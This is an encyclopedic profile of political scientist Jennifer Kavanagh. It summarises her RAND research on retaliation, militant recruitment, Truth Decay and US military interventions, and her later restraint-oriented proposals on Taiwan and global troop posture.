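# Jennifer Kavanagh: From RAND Political Scientist to Carnegie and Defense Priorities

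## Who is Jennifer Kavanagh, and how did she become a defense analyst?

Jennifer Kavanagh is an American political scientist who studies when the United States should use military force and where it should station its troops. She is a senior fellow and director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, a research organization in Washington that favors a smaller American military role abroad. She came there from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and, before that, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does much of its work under contract to the US government. (A different Jennifer Kavanagh writes on simple living.)

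Her degrees and posts appear in Defense Priorities' *Jennifer Kavanagh*, her current staff biography, and in WGBH's *Jennifer Kavanagh*, a profile from her RAND years. In outline:

- Harvard University: bachelor's degree in government, with a minor in Russian.
- 2005 and 2006: first RAND publications, on stress and deployment.
- 2011: doctorate in political science and public policy, University of Michigan.
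- Until 2022: senior political scientist at RAND, and for three years director of its army strategy program.
- March 2022: senior fellow in Carnegie's American Statecraft Program.
- July 2024: senior fellow and director of military analysis at Defense Priorities.

While at RAND she also taught research methods at Georgetown University, where she remains an adjunct professor in the Security Studies Program.

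### Three employers and their vocabulary

A defense think tank employs researchers to study military questions from outside the armed forces, such as how many troops a plan needs, what a past war achieved, or whether a base is worth its cost. It can't command troops or pass laws, so its influence depends on whether officials, legislators and journalists use its work. Kavanagh's three employers differ widely in who funds them and in whether the organization itself takes a side.

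RAND's main customer is government. The division that issued Kavanagh's first report works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the intelligence agencies, allied governments and foundations. Another part of RAND, the Arroyo Center, is the US Army's federally funded center for studies and analysis. Kavanagh was associate director of the center's strategy program, according to an AcademyHealth biography, before she became the program's director. She also led a project on Truth Decay, RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in American public life.

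The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910, is older and does not exist to serve a government client. Its *2022 Annual Report* lists its donors and states its purpose as independent analysis, support for diplomacy and the training of new scholars. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, a rule it included with its *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022), in which Kavanagh introduced herself to readers. She wrote that she had spent ten years studying how military and nonmilitary power fit together, and had consistently found military power essential but useful only for certain kinds of objectives.

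Defense Priorities' mission is to promote a strategy of restraint. It takes money only from American individuals and foundations, not from the US or any foreign government, so the Pentagon is not a client. The organization had adopted this general position before Kavanagh arrived, which matters when reading her work there, just as it matters that RAND's clients often choose RAND's questions.

Restraint, in this sense, is the view that the United States should define its vital interests narrowly, use force less often, and make fewer defense commitments. It is not pacifism. In the announcement of her appointment, *Jennifer Kavanagh joins Defense Priorities as a senior fellow* (Kavanagh and King, 2024), Kavanagh said hard power has a role in protecting national interests, but one "much narrower than what we observe today."

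Much of the argument over restraint is about force posture, or where a country keeps its troops, bases and equipment, and in what numbers. The usual defense of a large posture abroad is deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Stationing a brigade in Poland is a decision about posture, but whether the brigade deters Russia is a separate and harder question, because if Russia doesn't attack, there is little evidence of why.

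### First work at RAND

Kavanagh was publishing at RAND six years before she finished her doctorate, though her employers' biographies don't give her job title or dates for this period. Her work then focused on individual soldiers. Her RAND report *Stress and Performance* (2005) reviews research on how stress affects job performance, with deployment in mind. Some studies found that performance fell as stress rose, while others found that it was best at moderate stress, because people under too little stress are not alert and people under too much cannot concentrate. She concluded that the military could help most by having people practice, under simulated stress, the skills they would need on deployment. Groups trained this way tended to communicate and work together better.

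RAND paid for that report, which no client had commissioned, from donations and from the part of its defense contracts that allows for independent research. The following year she co-wrote a research brief, *Deployment, Stress, and Intention to Stay in the Military* (Miller, Kavanagh and Hosek, 2006), which summarized a study of how deployment affected military personnel and what the effects implied for policy.

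### When does violence lead to more violence?

At Michigan, Kavanagh shifted her research from soldiers to conflicts. Her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Protracted Terror Campaigns* (2011), opens with two episodes from the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that broke out in September 2000.

In January 2002 Israel killed Raed al-Karmi, a leader of the Palestinian Tanzim militia. Palestinian groups called off a month-old ceasefire and launched a series of suicide bombings, including one in Netanya in March that killed 30 civilians. Israel responded with Operation Defensive Shield, a ground offensive that reoccupied the cities of the West Bank. In March and April 2004, Israel killed two leaders of Hamas, Ahmed Yassin and Abd al-Aziz al-Rantisi. Palestinian militants again promised revenge, but the next suicide bombing did not come until August.

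Existing theories explained the first episode better than the second. If armed groups retaliate by reflex, or strike to signal resolve, Hamas should have responded violently in the spring of 2004, after losing two leaders within weeks. She thought theories about domestic political rivalry came closer but could not explain why local opinion mattered in some conflicts and not in others.

Her own answer has two steps, the first of which she called Retrospective Projection. People on each side consider what force and negotiation have achieved so far and how serious the present threat is. From this they estimate how well violence will serve their political aims ("military efficacy") and how likely a political solution is ("political optimism"). They demand violence when military efficacy exceeds political optimism. These demands should be stronger after the deaths of civilians than of soldiers.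 They should also be stronger where the dispute looks impossible to divide or where rival parties compete over security, and weaker as a conflict drags on without results.

The second step is Constituent Service. Governments and militant groups both depend on local supporters, so they retaliate when those supporters want retaliation and hold back when they don't.

On this account, Palestinian opinion changed between al-Karmi's death and the deaths of the Hamas leaders. Peace talks at Camp David had collapsed in July 2000, and the share of Palestinians who saw no hope of a settlement had doubled from 23 to 46 percent. Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon under pressure from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant movement, suggested that force could work. Defensive Shield weakened that belief. Palestinian support for continuing the uprising fell from over 80 percent to 63 percent during 2003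 and 2004, while optimism about a settlement rose from 30 percent in late 2002 to 63 percent in 2004.

### What the statistics show

To test this on more than a pair of episodes, Kavanagh used vector autoregression, a method for studying several things that all affect one another over time. Suppose the series are Israeli deaths, Palestinian deaths and support for Likud, Israel's main right-wing party. Each gets an equation that predicts its value this month from its own recent values and the recent values of all the others. In compact form,

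y(t) = μ + Γ₁y(t−1) + … + Γₚy(t−p) + ε(t),

where y(t) is the whole list of series in month t, μ is a set of constants, the Γ terms are the weights on each of the past p months, and ε(t) is whatever the past fails to predict. The weights themselves are hard to read. So the analyst gives one series a sudden push, say ten additional Israeli civilian deaths, and traces how the others move over the following months.

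A forecasting test indicated that the relationships changed at Defensive Shield, so she estimated them separately for the periods before and after it. She used monthly data for political reactions and weekly data for violent ones.

| Event | Reaction measured | Before Defensive Shield | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Israeli civilian deaths in a month | Likud's lead over Labor | Up 1.2 to 1.6 points in that month and the next two | No clear change |
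| 5 Israeli civilian deaths in a week | Palestinians killed | About 10 more over the next month | No clear change |
| 30 Palestinian civilian deaths in a month | Support for Fatah relative to Hamas | Down 0.5 points at once | Up 2 points two months later |
| 12 Palestinian civilian deaths in a week | Israelis killed | About 4 more by Fatah, then 2 more by Hamas | No clear change |

Fatah, the larger and more political of the two Palestinian groups, officially accepted a two-state solution, so Kavanagh interpreted a shift in support from Fatah to Hamas as a demand for violence, as she did a shift from Labor to Likud. As she predicted, both publics hardened and both sides retaliated after civilian deaths in the first period, but neither response was measurable in the second. Targeted killings, which were very popular with Israeli voters, followed attacks on civilians but not attacks on soldiers,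 which also fit her prediction. Each killing was associated with a gain of only about one point for Likud, the party that ordered them, and the gain fell just short of statistical significance.

The killings of leaders, with which she began, fit less well. She estimates that after Defensive Shield, Hamas still killed about three more people in the week when Israel killed one of its leaders. Before the offensive, it killed about three and a half more in the week after such a killing but about four fewer in each of the third and fourth weeks, a net decrease. The quiet of 2004 was an exception to her estimates for Hamas after the offensive. The two episodes are also not directly comparable, because al-Karmi's militia belonged to Fatah and the men killed in 2004 led Hamas. Israel killed too few Fatah leaders after the offensive for her to estimate how that group would have reacted.

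A simpler explanation for the decline in retaliation is that Israel had made it harder to carry out. Kavanagh rejected this as the main cause, pointing out that Palestinian groups kept attacking after 2002 but did so less often in direct response to Israeli operations. Their leaders also cited public opinion when they explained their decisions. But she also quoted a newspaper report that Hamas was struggling to raise money, pass down orders and dispatch bombers after the 2004 killings. Her model cannot separate the two explanations. It has no monthly measure of how effective people thought violence was, which she judged from polls and public statements. Instead, it uses the date of Defensive Shield to mark when Palestinians' faith in violence fell, and that offensive also put Israeli troops in their cities.

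This is part of a wider limit on what vector autoregression can establish about cause. It can show that Israeli deaths tend to precede a swing to Likud, how large the swing is and how long it lasts. Reading the swing as an effect of the deaths requires assuming that nothing outside the model drove both, and deciding which series moves first within a month. Kavanagh assumed that deaths affect opinion at once and that opinion affects violence only later. That is plausible, and she reported that other orderings fitted the data no better, but goodness of fit cannot show which way the influence runs. The data were also thin, because the first period of the uprising lasted only eighteen months and she had to estimate opinion between polls. She acknowledged most of this and wrote that her results describe associations even where a causal reading fails.

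### Northern Ireland

Her second case was the Northern Ireland conflict of 1969 to 1998, in which the British public had much less at stake. In most years fewer than one in ten voters in Britain named Northern Ireland as an important national problem, and the two main parties deliberately kept their policies similar. As she expected, attacks by the Irish Republican Army (IRA) moved British opinion only slightly. Two civilian deaths in Britain during Margaret Thatcher's government were associated with a rise of about 2.5 points in the Conservative lead, which was not statistically significant.

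British governments responded mostly with laws and policing. The Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 came straight after attacks on British civilians, and Parliament passed it four days after its introduction. Such measures sometimes won votes, particularly under Edward Heath in the early 1970s, but killings by the army never clearly did. Kavanagh concluded from this that arrests and open trials can weaken a militant group while provoking less anger than military operations.

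Constituent Service argues that leaders follow the public, but Northern Ireland fits that theory poorly. British voters wanted the troops out, yet every government kept them there and none was punished for it at the polls. Kavanagh acknowledged the problem and suggested that the issue mattered too little for a government to lose votes over it, and that leaders feared a civil war or felt an obligation to the Protestants of Northern Ireland. These explanations are reasonable, but they leave a theory in which leaders follow the public unless they have strong reasons not to.

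She had no regular polls from within Northern Ireland, so she compared election results with the violence of the preceding six months, which is suggestive at best. Catholic demands for retaliation were strong in the 1970s and faded as the IRA's campaign disappointed and political openings appeared. Protestant support for militants was high in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and returned in the 1990s. The responses to two IRA bombings fit that timing. There was no major Protestant reprisal after the Enniskillen bombing in 1987, but after the Shankill Road bombing in 1993, gunmen killed eight civilians at Greysteel. At elections, though, people most consistently reacted to paramilitary violence by staying home or turning away from the main parties.

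### Poverty and recruitment

That same year, Kavanagh published an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on who joins militant groups. The evidence for poverty, a common explanation, was contradictory. Some studies found that economic decline produced more terrorists, while studies of individuals found that terrorists were better off and better educated than average.

In *Selection, Availability, and Opportunity* (2011), Kavanagh proposed that both could be right. Militant groups can choose among volunteers and prefer educated ones. Educated people usually have better options, but in a poor economy they give up less by joining. Poverty should therefore raise participation among educated people and have little effect on people the groups would reject.

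She tested this on data about participation in Hezbollah that the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková had used in 2003. Their model gave poverty a single effect for everyone. Kavanagh added an interaction term, the product of poverty and education, which lets the effect of poverty differ with a person's schooling:

participation depends on a + b(poverty) + c(education) + d(poverty × education).

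If d is zero, poverty matters equally at every level of education. Kavanagh found instead that poverty raised the likelihood of joining Hezbollah only among people with at least a high school education. An average over the whole population would hide this difference. However, the result concerns a single organization, and it cannot separate the effect of Hezbollah's choice of recruits from that of the recruits' own lack of prospects, since both would produce the same interaction.

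## What did she study and lead at RAND?

Kavanagh's best-known project at RAND was largely outside military research, on a problem that Michael Rich, then RAND's president, called Truth Decay. Rich had spoken about the dangers of political polarization since 2005 and came to think that politicians and the public were losing respect for facts. He asked Kavanagh to help analyze the problem. In a joint interview that RAND (2017) published early in the work, Rich described a syndrome that went well beyond "fake news" and had no single culprit.

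### The Truth Decay model

Kavanagh and Rich (2018), in *Truth Decay*, defined the term as four linked trends in American public life over the previous two decades:

- People disagree more about facts, and about how to interpret facts and data.
- The line between opinion and fact has blurred.
- Opinion and personal experience have grown in volume and influence relative to fact.
- Trust in formerly respected sources of facts has declined.

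Kavanagh's example of the first trend was vaccines, whose benefits had once been a matter of wider agreement.

Kavanagh and Rich named four drivers. The first is cognitive bias, since people more readily accept information that confirms what they already believe. The second is change in the information system, including 24-hour news and social media. The third is competing demands on schools, which leave less time for critical thinking and media literacy just as information becomes harder to judge. The fourth is polarization, both political and demographic. They also identified "agents" that amplify the trends: the media, political actors and the government, foreign actors, and academia and research organizations, including RAND itself.

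They considered the most damaging consequences to be the erosion of civil discourse, political paralysis, people's withdrawal from political and civic institutions, and uncertainty about national policy. These can reinforce the trends, which can in turn reinforce the drivers. For example, polarized parties might dispute the basic facts behind a budget and fail to pass it, which could lower trust in Congress and drive the parties further apart.

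Such loops are plausible, but they make the model hard to test as a whole. If polarization is both a cause and a result, a rise in both polarization and distrust does not show which came first. Kavanagh and Rich called the report an initial exploration, and much of it is a research agenda.

The evidence for the four trends was also uneven. Trust was the easiest to document, because pollsters had asked about it for decades. In the 2017 interview, Kavanagh cited Gallup figures showing that over 20 years the share of Americans with high trust in newspapers and television news had fallen from 35 to 20 percent, and the share with high trust in Congress from 22 to 9 percent. She pointed to what anyone could see on a Twitter feed as evidence of the growing volume of opinion. The 2018 report left questions for later research, including how media content had changed over time.

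### Had it happened before?

Kavanagh and Rich compared the 2000s and 2010s with the 1890s, the 1920s and the 1960s. They chose periods with some of the same features, such as political unrest, rapid economic change and turmoil in the media. In the 1890s, newspapers printed invented stories for profit and political advantage, a practice known as yellow journalism. During the Vietnam War, personal experience and opinion became pervasive in news coverage.

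| Trend | In the earlier periods |
|---|---|
| Increasing disagreement about facts and data | No evidence found |
| Blurred line between opinion and fact | Present |
| Growing volume and influence of opinion | Present |
| Declining trust in institutions | Present, but less severe than today |

The claim that Truth Decay is new depends mostly on the first row, which is also the hardest to establish. Regular national opinion polls began only in the 1930s, so there is no direct measure of how far Americans disagreed about facts in the 1890s or 1920s. The 1960s also complicate the claim, because Kavanagh herself said in 2017 that officials had told the public untruths about Vietnam and that both supporters and opponents of the war had spread disinformation, which sounds like a dispute over facts. The main difference from the vaccine case is that the public could not check much of what was in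 dispute.

In RAND's *Truth Decay in the Coronavirus Moment* (2020), an interview from the first weeks of the pandemic, Kavanagh said that earlier periods seemed to have ended with a catastrophe, such as a war or the Great Depression, that made people see the harm in ignoring evidence. She called COVID-19 "exactly the worst-case scenario" she had imagined while writing the book, because fear was high, trust was low and many people were posing as experts. She hoped it would also be the shock that restored respect for evidence. Two years later, RAND still described Truth Decay as a threat to democracy.

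### Measuring the language of news

*Facts Versus Opinions* (Kavanagh, Marcellino and colleagues, 2019) summarized the most ambitious attempt to measure part of the model, a study of how the style of American news had changed since 1989 and how it differed between kinds of outlet.

The team took front-page stories from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* every eighth day, so the sample rotated through the days of the week. The national newspapers alone supplied more than 27,000 articles and 28 million words. For television, the researchers used transcripts of the flagship news programs on ABC, CBS and NBC and of prime-time programs on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Their online sample came from six heavily visited political sites, three on the left and three on the right.

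The researchers ran the text through RAND-Lex, a set of software tools that combines machine learning with text analysis. It counts words, phrases and characters and scores each body of text on 121 linguistic characteristics, such as emotion, uncertainty and personal perspective. They could then test whether two samples differed on each characteristic. They split the older outlets' coverage at 2000, when cable news audiences were growing quickly and internet use among Americans first passed 50 percent.

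| Comparison | Period | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers before and after 2000 | 1989–2017 | Later stories had fewer references to time, official titles and institutions, and more storytelling, emotion and personal perspective |
| Broadcast news before and after 2000 | 1989–2017 | Later programs had less precise language, and more unplanned speech, opinion and argument |
| Prime-time cable and broadcast news | 2000–2017 | Cable was much more subjective, abstract and argumentative |
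| Online outlets and newspapers | 2012–2017 | Online stories were more conversational and personal, and tried harder to persuade |

The differences between platforms were larger than the changes over time. In RAND's *Searching for Truth* (2019), Kavanagh said that newspapers had changed little and broadcast television slightly more. When asked, she said the study did not support the common complaint that the media had lost their objectivity. She said newspapers and broadcast television had "essentially the same amount of facts as ever."

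infoDOCKET's *New Report from RAND News in a Digital Age* (2019) reprinted the team's own cautions, which were that the results might not apply to other outlets and that some of the effects were relatively small. The sampling also explains part of the largest contrast. The broadcast sample consists of evening news programs, while the cable sample consists of prime-time shows, many of them led by pundits whose job is to give opinions. Kavanagh and her colleagues acknowledged that some of the gap was to be expected. Comparing general newspapers with political websites chosen from the left and right raises a similar problem.

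RAND-Lex also does not measure whether a statement is true. It would score a false story full of dates and official titles as traditional reporting and an accurate first-person account as subjective. The study is therefore evidence about the second and third trends, which concern the mix of opinion and fact, but offers little on the first. If the old outlets have barely changed, the growth of opinion comes mostly from newer outlets and from the people who have moved to them, and the text samples do not measure that movement.

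### A rival account

Others have used the term without RAND's model of the problem. In *Post-Truth and National Security* (2024), Gary Geipel, a political analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, credited RAND's scholars with the phrase but divided the problem into three parts: a preference for narratives over factual accounts, growing tribalism, and the breakdown of institutions that once corrected errors. He argued that news organizations, universities and even scientific bodies had often found it easier and more profitable to reinforce their audiences' narratives than to challenge them.

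Geipel disagrees with RAND's emphasis, although the 2018 report did list the media and academia among the agents of Truth Decay. If Geipel is right, some of the lost trust that Kavanagh and Rich counted as a symptom is a reasonable response to institutions that have become less reliable. Rich partly anticipated this point in 2017, saying that lower trust could be healthy when it led people to demand accountability and verifiable facts, and unhealthy when people rejected expertise by reflex. The Gallup figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of distrust.

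*Truth Decay Is a Threat to Democracy* (2022), which RAND published in the month Kavanagh moved to Carnegie, includes more of her advice on finding reliable sources. By the time Geipel wrote, the phrase "truth decay" had become part of the wider debate about national security.

### Running the Army's strategy research

Kavanagh did this work alongside her defense research. By June 2019 she was also director of the Arroyo Center's Strategy, Doctrine, and Resources Program, the army strategy program she led for three years. The program did studies for Army staff offices, including several of her own on military intervention.

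The Army did more than pay for the research. Her last large intervention study examined what the United States loses by staying out of a conflict, a question raised by William Hix, a retired major general. Her team finished the research in November 2019, but it then went through the Army's security and public affairs reviews and did not receive final approval until November 2021.

### Does one intervention lead to another?

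Pentagon planners estimate how many troops they will need by imagining sets of future contingencies. When Kavanagh examined their methods, the planners assumed that each deployment was independent of the last. If interventions come in clusters, an army sized for the average year will be too small in busy years.

She tested this in RAND's *Are U.S. Military Interventions Contagious over Time?* (2013), using 66 Army interventions from 1949 to 2010. Each involved at least a company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers, on a contingency or peacekeeping operation. She left out air strikes, humanitarian operations and small advisory missions, which place little strain on ground troops.

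Her main method was Poisson regression, which suits counts of events. In simplified form,

expected new interventions this year = exp(a + b × new interventions last year + c × other conditions).

Each additional intervention last year multiplies this year's expected number by exp(b), which is greater than 1 when b is positive. If b is zero, last year's number does not help predict this year's. The other conditions included economic growth, unemployment, the president's approval rating, US power, the number of ongoing conflicts worldwide and the end of the Cold War.

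Kavanagh estimated that an additional intervention in one year raised the likelihood of another the next year by at least 20 to 25 percent, and perhaps by as much as 50 percent. There were 66 interventions in 62 years, or about one a year, so at the lower estimate roughly one in every four or five additional interventions would lead to another the following year.

Wars themselves did not seem to explain why the interventions clustered. RAND's *Do U.S. Military Interventions Occur in Clusters?*, a brief on the study, reported little evidence that armed conflicts cluster once global political and economic conditions are taken into account. The number of conflicts in the world also was not strongly associated with how often the United States intervened. Kavanagh suggested that one deployment might lead to another by creating instability that seems to call for more troops, making the next deployment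 easier to justify at home, or requiring supporting operations elsewhere.

Kavanagh could not determine which of these was at work, or rule out a common cause. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for instance, the United States sent troops to several countries in response to one event, which would look like contagion in yearly data. Similarly, interventions became much more frequent from 1988, as the Cold War ended, and a general rise puts busy years next to each other even if no intervention causes another. Kavanagh controlled for this change, but her results depended somewhat on whether she dated it to 1987, 1988 or 1989. New interventions fell after 2004, probably because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were using up the available troops, so large wars can suppress new deployments as well as encourage them. She called her estimates preliminary and said they needed refinement before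 anyone used them in force planning.

A later and larger study, *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Ground Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2017), supported part of the idea. It included past US involvement in a country among the signs the Army could watch for to judge where it might go next.

### How often do interventions succeed?

Her team assembled a database of 145 US interventions from 1898 to 2016. In *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions*, Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues (2019) found that the United States had achieved its political objectives about 63 percent of the time, but had succeeded less often as its objectives became more ambitious.

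The threshold was higher than in the clustering study. To count, a ground intervention needed at least 100 person-years of presence, such as 100 soldiers for a year or 200 for six months. A naval intervention needed a carrier strike group or its earlier equivalent. An air intervention needed either combat or about 80 support aircraft for a year. The database left out covert and special forces missions because records of them are usually classified.

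The researchers then identified 492 objectives across the interventions and judged each one separately. Kavanagh and Frederick (2019) reported in the briefing *Characteristics of Successful Military Interventions* that 63 percent were successes, 29 percent partial successes and 8 percent complete failures. The United States did best when it pursued a narrow interest of its own inside the country where it intervened, and worst when it pursued broad regional goals such as upholding international norms.

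These percentages are based on objectives rather than whole interventions, so an operation that secured an airport but failed to establish a working government would contribute one success and one failure, although the failure might matter far more. An objective achieved after many years and thousands of deaths also counts the same as one achieved in a week.

Planners had particular trouble predicting how long interventions would last. They expected the Korean War to last less than six months, but it lasted three years. They expected to be in Vietnam for three years and stayed for thirteen. A military advisory mission to Taiwan, planned for less than a year, lasted twenty-eight. Longer interventions were no more likely to succeed. Kavanagh and Frederick warned that this does not prove that staying longer is useless, because difficult missions tend to last longer. They concluded only that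 governments should not expect an extension to help unless they also change the strategy.

The same caution applies to their advice on force size. They found that larger forces helped in combat and that nation-building needed many troops, often more than planners expected. Advanced technology was more useful for defeating an enemy than for rebuilding a country. But presidents decide where to intervene and how many troops to send partly based on the chances of success, so the record cannot show what would have happened with a different force.

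### What happens when the United States stays out?

In *Assessing Trade-Offs in U.S. Military Intervention Decisions* (2021), Frederick, Kavanagh and colleagues studied both U.S. interventions and cases in which the United States could plausibly have sent troops but did not, because interventions alone cannot show whether it needed to intervene. They identified 286 wars and crises since 1946 that directly threatened the United States or a treaty ally, endangered countries in a region of high strategic importance, or caused a severe humanitarian disaster. The United States began a new intervention in 50 of them, already had forces in place in 64, and stayed out of the other 172.

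The new interventions met their objectives about 60 percent of the time, close to the earlier figure. When the United States stayed out, its interests more often ended up better off than worse off, and the researchers found few cases in which intervention would probably have been the better choice. They gave Nicaragua in 1978 as an example of a missed opportunity and contrasted it with Costa Rica's civil war in 1948, where American restraint helped neighboring countries arrange a settlement, and the 2006 crisis over Iran's nuclear program. They cautiously concluded that since 1945 the United States "could be over-intervening in aggregate."

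The team also asked when to intervene and with how many troops. It counted an intervention as early if it began within six months of the start of the war or crisis. Large interventions typically involved more than 20,000 ground troops. In the database, early interventions were somewhat more likely to meet their objectives. Large ones did better than small ones in the case studies, but they also included some of the worst failures. The 1991 Gulf War went well because American troops could decisively shift the local balance of power. In Korea, the large force saved the South from defeat, but China's entry, which Washington had not foreseen, turned the war into a long stalemate.

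Fifty interventions are too few to settle such questions statistically. Only 12 began late, and none of those was large, so the database can't be used to compare early large interventions with late large ones. The researchers described their figures as patterns and relied more on 45 short case studies and four detailed counterfactuals, which considered what might have followed from a different decision in Korea, Iran, Bosnia or Libya. Counterfactuals can account for local circumstances, but they depend on judgment about events that never happened.

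The finding about over-intervention depends heavily on that judgment. Governments are more likely to stay out when their side is already winning or when little is at stake, so cases without intervention should often turn out well regardless. The comparison still shows that many crises affecting US interests ended acceptably without American troops, which is enough to challenge the assumption that inaction is the greater risk. Kavanagh and Frederick (2023) made the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, in *Why U.S. Military Interventions Fail and What to Do About It*, a year after Kavanagh left RAND.

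## What has she argued at Carnegie and Defense Priorities?

Kavanagh joined the American Statecraft Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. In her introduction for Carnegie, she used the main lesson of her RAND research, that military power works only for certain aims, to criticize US strategy. She wrote that after the Cold War, the United States had such a large military lead that it could largely neglect its nonmilitary tools. That was no longer true, she argued, but the United States still approached Russia and China mainly as security problems.

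Kavanagh's work at Carnegie focused on Asia and the Middle East. She has continued to use ideas from two essays she co-wrote for *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. In January, she and the defense analyst Kelly Grieco argued that the United States could not surpass China's power in Asia but could still balance it. In May, she and the China scholar Isaac Kardon argued that China was more likely to pressure Taiwan than to seize it. She cited both essays in a 2026 Brookings policy paper, *A strategy for staying out*, which summarizes their reasoning. It says that China would have to cross open water to conquer Japan or the Philippines, and that neighbors with long traditions of independence would probably arm themselves rather than submit. It also says that Beijing already had a strategy of gradual pressure against Taiwan that avoided the risks of an invasion.

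Defense Priorities hired Kavanagh in July 2024 to build a new line of research. In the announcement, Edward King, the organization's president, said she would provide military analysis and advice on force structure, or how many units of each kind the armed forces should have. Kavanagh said she wanted to set priorities among US defense commitments, so that the country would be less likely to overstretch itself or enter new wars. Since then she has proposed in detail which units should leave which bases.

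### The case against fighting for Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory. Since 1979 the United States has followed a policy of strategic ambiguity, declining to say whether it would fight to defend the island. Kavanagh thinks that the policy was reasonable when US forces dominated the Taiwan Strait and the commitment was a small burden, but that China's military buildup has made it dangerous.

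She first set out the argument at length in *The Taiwan Fixation* (2025), written with Stephen Wertheim, a senior fellow at Carnegie. They wrote that a war with China would probably kill more Americans and destroy more wealth than any since Vietnam, and that the United States might lose it. A president would still be under great pressure to fight, they argued, because staying out would mean certain blame for losing Taiwan, while fighting would leave some chance of victory. They compared this to Lyndon Johnson's position in the 1960s, when he sent troops to Vietnam despite doubting that a war there was necessary or winnable.

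They proposed preparing a "third option" before any crisis. Taiwan would build defenses strong enough to hold out, the United States would help from a distance, and the US position in Asia would no longer depend on who won. If China invaded, the United States could then stay out of the fighting, provided China did not attack US bases or warships.

At that point Kavanagh did not want Washington to announce any of this. When a critic, Sasha Chhabra, accused her and Wertheim of wanting an announcement, they replied in *Kavanagh and Wertheim respond* (2025) that it would be a mistake. They argued that the Pentagon should plan privately, over the next decade, to send arms but not troops. In public, they wanted the United States to stay ambiguous, which they said helped deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence.

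By March 2026 she had changed her position. In the Brookings paper she called for the United States to replace ambiguity with an explicit policy of nonintervention as quickly as feasible. She and Wertheim had earlier expected ambiguity to remain credible because political pressure might push even a reluctant president to intervene. In 2026 she treated the same pressure as a reason to give the policy up. Six months before, Michael Swaine, a China specialist at the Quincy Institute, which also favors restraint, had proposed a similar declaration, to be made only after gradual preparations (Swaine 2025).

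Her 2026 argument starts with the damage a war could do. She wrote that each side could lose tens or hundreds of thousands of people, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and that the fighting could turn nuclear. She put the possible cost to the world economy in the tens of trillions of dollars, citing a Bloomberg analysis with $10 trillion in its title. She also argued that more US defense spending might not restore the old advantage, because China could match it.

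Next she asked whether Taiwan is worth such a war. She quoted Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who told the Senate that Taiwan was "very important" but not an "existential" interest. The quote supports her case less than she suggests, because Japan's independence is not existential for the United States either, and she would keep US forces there to protect it. Her case therefore depends on the narrower claim that losing Taiwan would not tip the balance of power in Asia.

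The main military worry is that China could base submarines on Taiwan's eastern coast, where the water is deep, and radars and missiles in its mountains, and so threaten US forces as far away as Guam. Kavanagh replied that US sensors could still detect many of the submarines for now, that China's newer ones will be hard to find wherever they are based, and that satellites will do most of China's targeting. She relied partly on Jonathan Caverly's *So What?* (2025), in which he compared the threat from a China in control of Taiwan with the threat China already poses. Caverly divided an attack on a US carrier group into finding the ships, tracking them and hitting them, and asked what Taiwan would add at each step. Kavanagh concluded from this research that China's gains would be marginal, but conceded that the question is hard to settle in the abstract.

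She considered the economic loss more serious, because Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest chipmaker and a war would probably destroy its factories. She expected the United States to recover faster than China, since it owns the software and intellectual property used to design the most advanced chips. According to an industry forecast, the United States will make about 30 percent of those chips by 2032, six years after she was writing. That timeline fits poorly with a policy she wanted in place as soon as possible. She proposed delaying a conflict through diplomacy and trade, and counting on China's own need for TSMC to discourage an attack in the meantime.

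The policy has five parts:

- Move US forces back from China's coast.
- Strengthen the defenses of Japan and the Philippines.
- Give Taiwan responsibility for its own defense, with US arms, intelligence and investment.
- Speed up chip production in the United States.
- Seek reciprocal steps from China, such as fewer exercises near Taiwan in return for the removal of US missiles.

Troops would move first, and Washington would tell China and its allies of the new policy only once they were in place.

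Critics say Taiwan could not hold out alone even if it spent 10 percent of its GDP on defense. Kavanagh accepted that Taiwan might lose, but answered that avoiding the war matters more to the United States than preventing unification.

### Where the troops would go

US forces in East Asia are mostly in the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. It includes Okinawa, the Japanese island with most of the country's US bases, about 500 miles from China. The second island chain is farther out in the Pacific and includes Guam and Palau.

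Before she changed her mind about ambiguity, Kavanagh had proposed a U.S. withdrawal to the second island chain as part of a worldwide plan she wrote with Dan Caldwell, an Iraq War veteran and former senior adviser at the Defense Department. *Aligning global military posture with U.S. interests* (Kavanagh and Caldwell, 2025) assumed a flat defense budget and considered only changes the Trump administration could complete in its four years.

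| Location | Troops in mid-2025 | After the changes | Main moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 90,000 | About 60,000 | Three ground combat brigades, an aviation brigade and three of seven fighter squadrons leave |
| Middle East | About 40,000 | About a third as many | Forces leave Syria, Iraq and Kuwait; the largest base in Qatar closes |
| South Korea | 28,500 | About 10,000 | Most ground combat units and two fighter squadrons leave |
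| Japan | 55,000 | About 45,000 | 9,000 Marines leave Okinawa, 5,000 of them for Guam |
| Guam and the second island chain | 9,700 on Guam, few elsewhere | About 15,000 | Marines arrive from Okinawa |
| Taiwan | 500 | None | Military trainers leave |

Under the proposal, about 14,000 of the 26,000 US troops on Okinawa would stay, and Japanese forces would take over the island's frontline defense. The United States would operate three more submarines from Australia, because it still has an advantage over China under water. It would also end nearly all its training and counterterrorism missions in Africa.

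The plan relies on allies to fill the gaps, but Kavanagh and Caldwell did not want Washington to wait until the allies were able to. They argued that allies underspend because they expect American protection, so an early withdrawal would push them to act. If an ally responded slowly or not at all, its defenses would be weaker for some time.

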